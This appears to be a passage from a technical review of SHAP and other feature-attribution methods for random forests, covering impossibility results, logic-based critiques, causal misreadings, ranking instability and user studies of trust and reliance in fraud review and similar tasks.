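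Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem extends well beyond small examples. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is linear and complete, meaning that it satisfies efficiency. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which people use on neural networks.

Reading an attribution can be treated as a diagnostic test, in which someone uses the numbers to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near this case, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. If the range of possible models is rich enough, it includes some for which no such test beats guessing. For those models, the reader is at least as likely to answer "yes" when the right answer is "no" as when it is "yes".

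Suppose two forests predict a risk from blood pressure alone, and each of three blood pressure bands contains a third of the patients.

| | Low | Middle | High | Average | SHAP value, middle band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1 | 0% | 40% | 50% | 30% | +10 |
| Forest 2 | 50% | 40% | 0% | 30% | +10 |

When a model has only one feature, completeness means that the feature's SHAP value equals the model's output minus its average output, so a patient in the middle band gets +10 from both forests. Lowering the patient's blood pressure by one band would cut the predicted risk to 0% in forest 1 but raise it to 50% in forest 2. By linearity, the same argument applies to models that add up separate functions of several features.

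The theorems assume continuous inputs and a class of models that includes piecewise-linear functions. These assumptions suit neural networks. A forest's output changes in steps, so the theorems don't strictly apply to it, but the blood-pressure example shows that the same thing can happen with a forest.

SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to summarize the result as a proof that the two can't coexist. Attributions can also still show how a model behaves in some cases. If we know that a model is linear, we can find a feature's coefficient by dividing its interventional SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average. A dependence plot, which uses many patients, would distinguish the two blood-pressure forests because one plot rises and the other falls.

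The obvious remedy is to run the model again with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that for a precisely defined task, repeated evaluations of the model can do better than much more complicated attribution methods. A user who wants to know what the forest would output without the fever can change that one input. For a numerical feature, a program can try a hundred values and show the results in an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. A rejected applicant who wants to know what would lead to acceptance needs a counterfactual explanation, which is found by searching for small changes to the inputs that change the decision.

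A query can describe an impossible patient, as interventional SHAP can, but with a query the operator can see which record went into the forest. Changing one feature at a time can also miss a joint effect. For the patient with neither symptom, adding only a fever leaves the output at 0% and adding only a cough raises it to 5%, but adding both raises it to 85%.

### Whether a feature was needed for the class

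Operators often care more about the predicted class than its exact probability, and want to know which features determined it. Researchers in logic-based explanation make this question precise using abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take, and dropping any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and otherwise irrelevant.

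Suppose the two-tree forest predicts "disease" when its output is at least 50%. Without a cough, the patient with only a fever would be classified as "no disease" even if the fever were absent. Fever therefore doesn't affect this patient's class, but its SHAP value is +10. Fever still gets a positive value, +12.5, when SHAP is used to explain the label instead of the probability.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reported mismatches like this one, and worse ones, from a brute-force search of functions with a few yes-or-no features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) then showed how to build such functions with any number of features above a small minimum, though some of the constructions require an odd number and others an even number.

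In their most striking example, an irrelevant feature has the largest score. We can think of the model as an alarm with a power switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds only if the power is on and exactly one sensor reads 0. In the case being explained, the power is on and all three sensors read 1, so the alarm is silent. The three sensor readings guarantee silence on their own, and no other minimal set of feature values does, so the power switch is irrelevant. Yet each sensor gets a score of −0.12, and the power switch gets +0.17.

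A relevant feature can also get a SHAP value of zero. In another of their functions, feature 3 decides whether the output copies feature 1 or feature 2, and all three features are 1 in the case being explained. Feature 3 is relevant because features 2 and 3 together guarantee the output. But features 1 and 2 have the same value here, and on average it makes no difference which of them the model copies, so feature 3's SHAP value is exactly 0.

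These examples are correct, but it is unclear how much they matter for real forests. Huang and Marques-Silva assume that all combinations of inputs are equally likely, and they prove that misleading cases exist but not that they are common. Of the 4.3 billion possible functions of five yes-or-no features, their lower bound on the number that give some relevant feature an attribution of zero is 14. They describe their bounds as fairly loose, so the true number may be far higher.

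It's also debatable whether the alarm's scores are wrong. Learning that the power is on raises the probability that the alarm will sound, so the dummy condition doesn't require a score of zero, and +0.17 is a correct measure of that effect. The mistake is to read the score as a measure of what the class depended on, which people are more likely to do when they see phrases like "feature importance".

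The researchers' position has shifted. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". A year later, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blamed only the value function and kept Shapley's rule. Their example is a small regression tree. If feature 1 is on, the output is 1. If it is off, the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is on and −0.5 when it isn't. With both features on, feature 1 alone fixes the output at 1, but it gets a SHAP value of 0, while feature 2 gets 0.25. Adding feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after feature 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so its two contributions cancel. Because the features are independent, conditional and interventional SHAP give the same values.

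Their main repair is a value function about guarantees:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the class} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Shapley's formula then gives zero to every irrelevant feature and a positive score to every relevant one. In the regression tree, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. (For a numerical output, "the same class" means within a chosen distance of the prediction.) In the alarm, each sensor gets 1/3 and the power switch gets 0. These are the scores for the two-tree forest:

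| Patient | Class | Ordinary SHAP: Fever, Cough | Repaired: Fever, Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | disease | +30, +32.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Fever only | no disease | +10, −32.5 | 0, 1 |
| Cough only | no disease | −30, +12.5 | 1, 0 |
| Neither symptom | no disease | −10, −12.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The new scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so a patient with a predicted risk of 51% and a patient with a predicted risk of 99% can have identical explanations. The scores therefore don't show an operator how high the risk is or what raised it.

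They are also hard to compute. For the 3-SAT forest in the proof by Marzouk and colleagues, checking whether the label is guaranteed to stay "no" amounts to checking that the puzzle has no solution. Létoffé and colleagues offer a partial fix that takes less computation. It replaces the model's output with 1 if the class matches the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. They tested it on six small decision trees from the earlier work, with 112 cases in total. The ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. But those trees were already known to cause problems, and the fix has no guarantee for models with only two classes.

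*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended the counterexamples to models whose output changes gradually. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compared ordinary SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the repaired scores. They rated how well the two agreed on each case's top five features from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the first few places. Average agreement was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on census records and 0 on images of handwritten digits.

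They describe this as "essentially no correlation", though that hardly fits the iris data, and conclude that scientists should reassess the most significant findings based on SHAP. That doesn't follow, because the two programs measure different things. Their low agreement shows that an analyst can't substitute one for the other, but it doesn't show that SHAP misreports what it measures. None of the models was a random forest. For complex models, nuSHAP checks its guarantees only against a sample of cases, so a set of features that "guarantees" the class in the sample may fail to do so elsewhere.

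For an operator who wants to know what determined the class, the abductive explanation is clearer than any score: "The model predicts no disease because there is no cough, whether or not there is a fever." Its counterpart, a contrastive explanation, is a minimal set of features that could change the class if their values were different. For this patient, that set is Cough alone. For a real forest, an abductive explanation may have to list many features, because it must guarantee the class for every conceivable combination of the remaining features' values, including combinations no patient could have.

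### What would happen to the patient

All the tools so far concern the model. Suppose a doctor gives the patient with both symptoms a medicine that suppresses the cough. The forest's output drops from 85% to 0%, but the patient still has the disease, because the medicine removed only a sign that the forest uses to predict it.

The attribution can even point in the wrong direction. Imagine a company with 1,000 unhappy customers and 1,000 happy ones. It gives every unhappy customer a discount, which cuts their chance of leaving from 60% to 40%. Happy customers get no discount, and 10% of them leave. A forest that knows only who had a discount will predict 40% for those who did and 10% for those who didn't, against an average of 25%. For a customer with a discount:

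| Quantity | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| SHAP value of the discount | +15 |
| Change in the forest's output if the discount input is switched off | −30 |
| Change in the real chance of leaving if the company withdraws the discount | +20 |

All three numbers are correct, but a manager who reads the +15 as "discounts drive customers away" and cancels the discounts will lose 200 more customers.

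A better forest wouldn't help, since it would only estimate the 40% and the 10% more precisely. Adding each customer's satisfaction as a feature wouldn't help either, because every unhappy customer got a discount, so the data contain no example of what happens without one. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which are even more rarely true.

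A feature can get credit for a prediction even if it has no connection to the outcome. Suppose a good model predicts who is ill from forehead thermometer readings, and the thermometer reads too high in warm rooms. The model will learn to correct for this, so room temperature will get a SHAP value in every prediction. Removing that feature would make the model worse, even though changing the temperature of the room would do nothing for the patients.

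This misreading is hard to prevent because people expect explanations to help them act. That is part of why Kumar and colleagues criticize Shapley-based explanations. Their mathematical objection, which includes the objection to linearity, is that Shapley's rule brings in properties that may not match what we want from an explanation. They also find that these explanations fall short of established accounts of what people expect from an explanation. They advise against using Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

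That warning about use seems right, but the exception is broader than it sounds. Developers have good reasons to ask how a prediction differs from the average for a comparison group, and the question is clear. Someone who wants to change the outcome is asking a different question, for which SHAP values can at most suggest what to test. The best evidence is an experiment, such as giving the discount to a random half of the unhappy customers. Where an experiment is impossible, a causal study can use existing records if it states its causal assumptions and if similar people received different treatment.

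### Whether the explanation would stay the same

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

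Some disagreement between attribution methods is harmless, since they may define a feature's absence differently or use different comparison groups. The danger is that an analyst who tries several methods can pick whichever explanation looks best. Analysts lose most of that freedom if they first decide what question they are asking, and choose the value function and comparison group to match.

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the importance scores of the model it describes. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

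The proof takes four lines. Suppose one training run produces a model that gives Fever the higher score, and another produces a model that gives Cough the higher score. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the two. How much this matters in practice depends on how often training runs disagree.

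Feature rankings often differ between boosted-tree models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, the order of two correlated features differed between models 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This happens because whichever of two similar features the first boosted tree happens to use captures most of their shared signal, leaving little for the other to add in later trees.

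The trees in a random forest don't depend on one another in this way, so chance differences between them tend to average out. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the ratio of the importance scores of two interchangeable features approaches 1 as the forest grows, with a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ trees.

The earlier example of two symptoms that usually occur together shows the size of the effect. There, path-dependent SHAP favours whichever symptom the trees split on first, and both average 24 points if each tree is equally likely to start with either. From one random seed to another, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2.4 points with 100 trees and 1.1 points with 500. (Interventional SHAP avoids this variation, but only because every tree in this example computes the same function.)

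SHAP values are stable in a large forest, but retraining can still reverse the order of two equally important features. Fever might have 24.5 points and Cough 23.5 before retraining, and the reverse afterward. A bar chart that ranks one above the other makes this one-point difference look meaningful.

New training data are a bigger problem than new seeds, because extra trees can't average out a quirk in the sample they all share. If Fever happens to predict the disease slightly better in this year's records, most trees may split on it first, and it will get more credit. Next year's records could reverse this. The 68% figure comes from boosted trees, so it doesn't show how often a forest's ranking would change.

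A developer can find out by refitting the forest, both with new seeds and on resampled data, and looking at the spread of each feature's importance. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over the refits and reporting a tie when the difference between two features is too small to distinguish from noise. Their formula for the number of models needed is

$$M_{\min} = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

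where $\Delta$ is the true gap between two features' scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from one refit to the next. If the noise is roughly normal, this leaves about a 5% chance of getting the order wrong. With a gap of 1 point and a standard deviation of 4, it takes 44 forests. With a gap of 5 points, two are enough.

Averaging attributions across retrained models helps someone who wants to know what models of this kind generally learn from the data, but not an applicant whom one particular forest has rejected. Caraker and colleagues write that a lender's stated reason for a refusal can amount to a coin toss, since retraining might have put debt ahead of income. But the accurate reason is the one that applies to the model the lender used, even if another training run would have given a different reason or a different decision. The instability comes from the lender's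 modelling, and is worth testing for before the forest goes into use.

Refitting does not protect against deliberate deception. A model's owner can make its attributions look harmless, so an outside auditor needs to be able to run the model directly.

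## Experiments on SHAP explanations, trust and decisions

An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping the person reading it. To find out whether SHAP helps, researchers have shown people a model's predictions with and without SHAP values and compared their opinions and decisions. The conclusions they can draw depend heavily on what they measured.

### Opinions and behaviour

A trust questionnaire measures how far people agree with statements about a system, such as "The system is reliable." Other questions cover how clear an explanation was, or how confident people are in their own decisions. Confidence in a decision differs from trust in the model, since an analyst may feel most certain when she overrules it.

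Behavioural measures are based on the decisions people make. Agreement is the share of final decisions that match the model's advice, and switching is the share of initial decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. Researchers also record decision time, because operators who spend longer on each case get through fewer cases.

None of these measures shows whether people follow the model in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis describe two rates that come closer, which Max Schemmer and others proposed in 2023:

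- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person's first judgement was wrong and the model's advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both rates require the person to make a judgement before seeing any advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which worked this way. The drawback is that people at work often see the advice first, as a fraud analyst usually does when she opens a case and the model's score is already there. Someone who has already committed to an answer may be slower to abandon it.

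### One hundred cases

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 payments as "fraud" or "not fraud", first alone and then with a model's advice. She does this for one set of payments without explanations and for a similar set with them. When her first answer matches the advice, she keeps it.

| First answer | Model's advice | Cases | Right at the end, no explanation | Right at the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
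| right | right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| wrong | right | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| right | wrong | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The explanation raises relative AI reliance from 80% (24/30) to 90% (27/30) and lowers relative self-reliance from 40% (6/15) to 20% (3/15). She gains three correct decisions and loses three, so her accuracy stays at 80%.

With the explanation, she agrees with the model in 94 cases instead of 88, but she accepts 17 of its 20 mistakes instead of 14. The model alone would also have been right 80 times, so she adds nothing to its accuracy in either condition. A researcher who measured only agreement would miss the additional accepted mistakes and might report that the explanation had made her rely on the model more. She might well report more trust in it on a questionnaire, too.

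The gains and losses also cancel out only if all mistakes cost the same. If the three lost cases were large frauds and the three gained cases were small legitimate purchases, the explanation would have cost the company money even though accuracy stayed at 80%.

An experiment needs many reviews to detect a change like this, because few of them count toward the second rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about 80 cases in which the person starts out right and the model is wrong. Only 15 in 100 cases here meet that description, so each condition would need about 540 reviews.

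### Eight kinds of SHAP explanation

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. Only five were professional fraud analysts, although many of the others knew machine learning well. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and the health of pregnant women. The models were logistic regressions and boosted trees built with LightGBM; none was a random forest.

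For each case, the participant saw the model's score, how it compared with other scores, and the underlying data. Most cases also came with a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values and short sentences based on them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". The participant chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. The layout never changed, but the charts used eight different value functions. Some cases had no explanation, as a control.

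The results are odds ratios relative to that control, adjusted for differences between cases and participants. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The last column shows how often the feature with the largest SHAP value on the chart also had the largest value in a slower, more exact calculation.

| How absent features get their values | Accuracy | Confidence | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All set to zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 90% |
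| All set to their averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 83% |
| Drawn evenly from a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 86% |
| Drawn together from background data (interventional SHAP) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Drawn separately from background data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 82% |
| Drawn to fit the known features (conditional SHAP) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 63% |
| Taken from similar cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 53% |
| Drawn from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 90% |

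No variant reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. If participants were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, the ratio of 0.76 for interventional SHAP implies that they would be right in 75% of cases with one (95% interval about 68% to 81%). The data are therefore as compatible with a serious loss of accuracy as with no effect.

Confidence rose most with conditional SHAP, which had an odds ratio of 1.58. If 40% of decisions carried "strong" confidence without an explanation, that ratio would raise the share to 51%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but this overstates the result for interventional SHAP. Its odds ratio of 1.11 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.87 to 1.42, so it may have had no effect. The study did not test path-dependent SHAP.

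The researchers trained neural networks to approximate the SHAP values so that the charts would appear quickly. As the last column shows, these networks were least accurate for two of the three variants that raised confidence most, which is another reason for caution. For conditional SHAP, the chart often had the wrong feature at the top, so it's hard to say whether participants were responding to conditional SHAP or to errors in approximating it.

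In the researchers' tests, common technical scores for explanations, such as how concentrated the SHAP values are on a few features, did not seem to predict what people thought of the explanations. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a risk of "automation bias", which usually means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. They use the term for a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy, and they don't report how often people accepted wrong scores with and without explanations. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth. They may have followed the wrong scores, or the same cases may have been hard for both them and the model, but neither possibility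 would show that SHAP made the problem worse.

Each participant also gave only one answer per case, after seeing the score, so nobody can calculate the two reliance rates from these reviews. But the researchers have published the data, and counting the wrong scores participants accepted in each condition would be a better test of automation bias.

### Students checking a forest's alerts

Three of the experiments used random forests. In the earliest, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked students to decide whether a forest's positive predictions, called alerts in the paper, were right. The forest used five census features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. All the students saw the features, the forest's probability and its base value.

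In the main part of the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten alerts twice each, first without SHAP values and then with them. They were right 59% of the time the first time and 61% the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. That result alone would not show that the effect was small, but a further test ruled out an overall difference of five percentage points or more for these students. In a separate set of tasks, SHAP values made no meaningful difference to how much mental effort the students reported.

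One weakness of the design is that the SHAP values always came on the second viewing, so their effect can't be separated from the effect of a second look. Another is that people may need little help finding the important features among five.

The forest had labelled every case positive, so students accepted its advice when they called an alert correct and overruled it when they called an alert false. Weerts and colleagues report a single accuracy across correct and false alerts. The students could therefore have accepted more of both, as the reviewer did in the 100-case example, without changing that accuracy.

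Their second experiment used a random forest that predicted from 13 features whether pupils would pass mathematics. The 57 participants were mostly graduate students who knew something about SHAP. One group saw one set of pupils with SHAP values and another set without, and the other group saw the reverse. SHAP values again had no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

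The participants' written reasons did change. For one pupil, 2 of 20 people without SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 with them. For another, mentions of previous failures rose from 5 of 20 to 11 of 25. SHAP drew people's attention to features they might have ignored, but there is no sign that this improved their decisions.

### Fraud analysts and a working forest

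The other two forest experiments took place in a more realistic setting, with analysts who reviewed payments to a large online retailer. The retailer's system used a random forest to approve low-risk payments and reject high-risk ones automatically, and passed the uncertain ones to people. In the first experiment, described in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts judged payments in three stages, with only the transaction data, then with the forest's score as well, and finally with an explanation added.

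The explanations listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. They came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which implements the Saabas method.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and a more realistic design. They used the actual fraud rate of 15% instead of equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, and gave analysts the new option of passing a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300. They also added two new controls. One showed randomly chosen features as the explanation, and the other showed features clearly unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment time.

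| What the analysts saw | First: accuracy | First: time | Second: accuracy | Second: time | Second: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 66 s | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 58 s | 11.6% |
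| Data, score and random features | | | 82.7% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 62 s | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, accuracy with SHAP was almost nine percentage points higher than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it wasn't. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval from just below zero to about 18 points, so the gain was close to significant.

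The baseline for SHAP was also weak. With the score alone, the analysts did barely better than guessing, and 11 points worse than with transaction data alone. With SHAP, they recovered most of that loss but were still slightly less accurate than with the data alone.

In the second experiment, the score had the opposite effect, raising accuracy by almost six points and saving time. SHAP brought no further improvement. One reason for the reversal may be that the analysts expected fraud to be fairly rare, as it is in their normal work, and judged badly when half the payments were fraudulent.

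Accuracy is a poor measure in the second experiment, because approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used a measure of lost revenue. A missed fraud costs three times the value of the payment, and a wrongly blocked customer costs 0.8 times the value, to allow for lost sales now and later. The total is a percentage of what the retailer would earn if every decision were right. (These weights are estimates, which the researchers based on transaction data and conversations with the analysts.)

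None of the explanations changed lost revenue significantly compared with the score alone. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% with SHAP. That difference wasn't significant either, but only about 75 payments in each condition were fraudulent, so the experiment can't rule out a real decline.

The analysts were significantly slower with SHAP than with the score alone, by an average of 16 seconds per payment. These times include a ten-minute penalty for every payment passed to a senior colleague. The share of such payments rose from 2.2% to 3.2%, which adds 6 seconds to the average, so the analysts themselves seem to have taken about 10 seconds longer per payment. The penalty also accounts for the entire difference in time between SHAP and the random features.

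With the random and irrelevant features, the analysts reported less confidence and rated the information much lower in quality, so they could apparently tell these explanations from real ones, but their decisions were about as good. They felt sure of 24% of decisions with the score alone. This share rose significantly with TreeInterpreter (33%) and LIME (36%), but not with SHAP (27%). SHAP did improve their opinion of the information, which they rated as high quality in 64% of cases, against 54% with the score alone.

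Participants in both experiments saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. In the second, the analysts saw SHAP before any other kind of explanation, and the random and irrelevant features last. Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession, although they were all the analysts available at the company that ran the fraud system.

Analysts in both experiments saw the score before giving any judgement, so the two reliance rates can't be calculated. It is also unclear what accepting the model's advice would mean here. The payments went to the analysts because the forest's scores were too high for automatic approval and too low for automatic rejection.

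All the professional fraud analysts in these studies worked with Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Feedzai also employed several of the researchers, including Sérgio Jesus, who worked on all three studies. The studies therefore aren't fully independent of one another. But a company that sells such software has little reason to play down the value of explanations.

### Data scientists who misread the plots

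People can't benefit from SHAP values they don't understand. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who should find the plots easier to understand than most operators do. Some participants used SHAP with a LightGBM model, and others used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and so needs no separate explanation method.

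The researchers first watched 11 data scientists work, five with SHAP and six with the GAM. They had tampered with the training data. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four participants noticed anything odd about the spike. One SHAP user ran a separate test, found the same pattern and concluded "All's good!" On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

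These 11 people also completed a standard trust questionnaire before and after answering questions with the tool. Their average score went from 3.7 to 3.9, a change that means little with so few people. None of the other experiments described so far used a full trust questionnaire. This one asked about trust in the explanation tool, so its scores provide no direct evidence about an operator's trust in a forest.

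A survey of 197 data scientists then tested how well they read the plots. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the axis showing each feature's contribution in a local explanation, and 55% didn't understand it at all. Many thought it showed the model's prediction. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, but the SHAP users read their plots less accurately and found the task more demanding. Their plots were in log-odds, so plots for a random forest, which use percentage points, might have been easier to read.

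About half of the participants saw plots on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations and rated the model just as ready for use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably. People with more experience of machine learning tended to rate it lower.

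The survey by Kaur and colleagues shows that a favourable opinion of an explanation is weak evidence that the person has understood it. It can't show that SHAP made anyone trust the model too much, because no group worked without a tool.

### Explanations in words

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models turn SHAP values into short written explanations of an XGBoost model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. They collected 2,730 judgements on five tasks and found that the text did not improve accuracy on any of them. In one task, the text seemed to make unreliable predictions harder to notice.

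However, the same two language models served as judges in place of human readers. Their "confidence" was a number from 1 to 5 that they gave with each answer. The experiment may help developers who want to give SHAP explanations to language models, but it provides no direct evidence about human trust.

The first task was a hard test of an explanation, even with a language model as the judge. The judge had to estimate the size of the forecast's error. It was right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's general performance figures, and 39.2% when it also had the written explanation. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%. SHAP values describe how a model reached its forecast, so there was little reason to expect a written version of them to reveal the error.

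### Favourable results

Clinicians often say that they like SHAP. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a survey of 12 cardiologists who read SHAP-based heartbeat reports written with the help of a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most of the cardiovascular clinicians thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview. Eight wanted to combine it with other kinds of explanation, such as counterfactuals for uncertain cases. Five stressed that trust takes a long time to build and depends on continuous use, which a short experiment can't reproduce.

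These opinions matter for getting clinicians to agree to use a system. But the cardiologists' survey only asked respondents whether the reports increased their trust. It didn't compare trust between people who saw the reports and people who didn't, or test whether respondents could identify a wrong prediction.

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* examined SHAP in everyday use. A hospital gave 156 nurses explanations of their computer-generated schedules, and about half viewed the explanations regularly. Nurses who used the explanations more were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.46. The paper acknowledges that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at the explanations, and it did not test whether the nurses understood them.

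Weerts and colleagues mention a 2014 experiment in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko found that explanations of this kind helped people predict a model's output. This is useful to a developer who wants to know how a model will behave, but an operator can already see the output and needs to know whether it is right.

An experiment by Scott Lundberg and others, which Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss, comes closest to an operator's work. Five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge whether patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But they never saw the model's prediction without the explanations, so the prediction alone may have caused the improvement, as the score seems to have done for the fraud analysts in the second experiment.

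## Why explanations can raise confidence without improving reliance

In the experiments on SHAP, explanations often changed how people felt about their decisions without improving the decisions, but few of those experiments could show why. Researchers have mostly studied the causes using other kinds of explanation and simpler tasks, such as mazes and beer reviews, where they can control how often the model is wrong.

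### Reasons for a score are not evidence that it is right

The two-tree forest gives a patient with both symptoms a risk of 85%, with 30 points for Fever and 32.5 for Cough. About 15% of such patients don't have the disease, and their bars look the same as those of the patients who do. A doctor can learn more only by comparing the bars with information the forest doesn't have. If she suspects that the thermometer is faulty, the 30 points for Fever give her a reason to doubt the score.

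An explanation helps an operator judge a prediction only if it tends to look different when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a forest is right in 80% of cases, and its explanations seem plausible in 90% of the cases it gets right and 85% of those it gets wrong. A plausible explanation then raises the chance that the forest is right from 80% to 81%. If only 30% of the wrong predictions came with plausible explanations, the chance would rise to 92%.

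*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. In the paper's maze example, finding the way out is slow, but if the model draws its path, anyone can quickly check whether the path crosses a wall. A list of important features rarely allows a check like this, because the model can rely on plausible features and still be wrong, or be right for bad reasons.

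One paper sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the model's recommendation and whether people working with the model did better than either alone. The explanation allowed verification in five results, and in all five, people with the model did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when they saw only the recommendation and the model's confidence. Feature importance was the explanation in 18 of the 29 results, none of them among the five that allowed verification.

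The match is somewhat suspect because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how the experiments had turned out. Outperforming both the person and the model is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could improve decisions without meeting it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In the earlier studies they reviewed, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made people agree with it tended to raise their accuracy. To remove this advantage, they chose cases on which the model and people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test.

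On the beer reviews, the model was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words that had most influenced the recommendation were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, these explanations helped people when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the model's mistakes there obvious and learned to rely on it less.

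Explanations prepared by a human expert brought no significant improvement over showing the model's recommendation and confidence alone, so poor explanations don't seem to be the main problem. But on the law questions, 63% of people rated the model's help as useful when they saw one kind of expert explanation, compared with 45% when they saw only the recommendation and confidence.

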